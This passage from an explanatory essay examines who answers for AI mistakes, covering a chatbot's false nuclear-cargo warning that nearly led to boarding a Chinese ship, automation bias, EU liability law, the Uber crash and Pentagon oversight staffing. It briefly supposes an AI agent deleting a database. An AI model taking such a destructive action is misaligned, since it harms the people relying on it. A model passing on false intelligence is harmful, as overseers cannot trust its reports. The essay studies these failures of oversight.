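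### The analyst and the Chinese ship

The intelligence analyst in Lillis and Cohen's story was effectively a reviewer and could have rejected the chatbot's claim about the ship's cargo. According to The Indian Express article *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst had given the chatbot both secret signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. Readers of the AI-written report that followed had less reason to be suspicious than someone who had seen the chatbot's answer.

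The mistake got through human review at first, but officials discovered it just before the operation to board the ship, when they looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report.

The analyst may have trusted the chatbot too much, but TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that it is unclear what checks the report went through or whether the analyst knew about the mistake. Unnamed sources described conditions that would make automation bias likely. Some intelligence officials said AI was putting analysts under pressure to work faster. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* adds that, according to several sources, younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny.

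The same article quotes a source who said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. A rule that merely required a human in the loop would not have prevented this incident, because a person asked the question, passed on the answer and planned the operation.

### Who answers for a machine's mistakes

A machine has no money or liberty to lose, so somebody else has to answer for its mistakes. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that it is getting harder to hold people responsible because many people contribute to what an AI agent does, the agent acts faster than they can intervene, and existing law assumes a sequence of human decisions. They also object to explaining a failure by calling the agent "autonomous", because the word obscures the role of the people who trained it, set its permissions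 and put it to use. If an agent deletes a database, for example, somebody gave it the power to do so.

Courts can sometimes deal with this under ordinary law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man had relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him.

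That case was easy because one company ran the chatbot and the loss was a sum of money. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for harder cases but later withdrew it. A revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People will be able to claim for injuries from defective AI without proving that its maker was careless, but they will still have to show a defect. It isn't obvious that a program is defective if it forecasts survival correctly but wrongly estimates how much a patient values his voice.

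Blame can also fall on a person with little control. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The risk of prison hadn't kept her attention on the road through hours when the car usually needed no help.

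Giving a reviewer a stake in the outcome can make her decisions worse if the penalties for her mistakes are unequal. In an invented example, a nurse loses 10 points if she overrides a program that was right, but only 2 if she follows one that was wrong, because her managers then blame the program. If she thinks the program is wrong with probability *q*, her expected loss is 10(1 − *q*) if she overrides it and 2*q* if she follows it. She therefore minimizes her expected loss by overriding only when *q* is above 10/12, or about 83%. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 50%. The unequal penalties would make her appear to have automation bias even if she judged every case perfectly. Albright's evidence that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes suggests that this can happen in practice.

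The study *It's the AI's fault, not mine* links seeing a mind in an AI system to blaming the system more. This supports Véliz's worry that designers will escape responsibility if people treat algorithms as moral agents. A company that gives its chatbot an emotional voice might therefore receive less of the blame for the chatbot's decisions without improving them.

Penalties for a mistake are most useful when they fall on whoever can fix its cause. The developers of the hospital score could have chosen a better target than cost, and an analyst's superiors can allow more time to check sources. But a mistake can only be penalized if somebody finds it, and nobody looked into Susan's operation.

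Outside investigators can look for mistakes that the people involved have no reason to report. After the story about the Chinese ship, three Democratic senators asked that the inspectors general be given unrestricted access to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated map data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. The material the senators released doesn't independently establish either failure.

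Routine oversight needs staff as well. The Pentagon has had an office for the responsible use of AI since 2022, but only three of its ten posts were filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). More than 1.3 million of the department's personnel used its GenAI.mil platform within five months, according to TechRadar.
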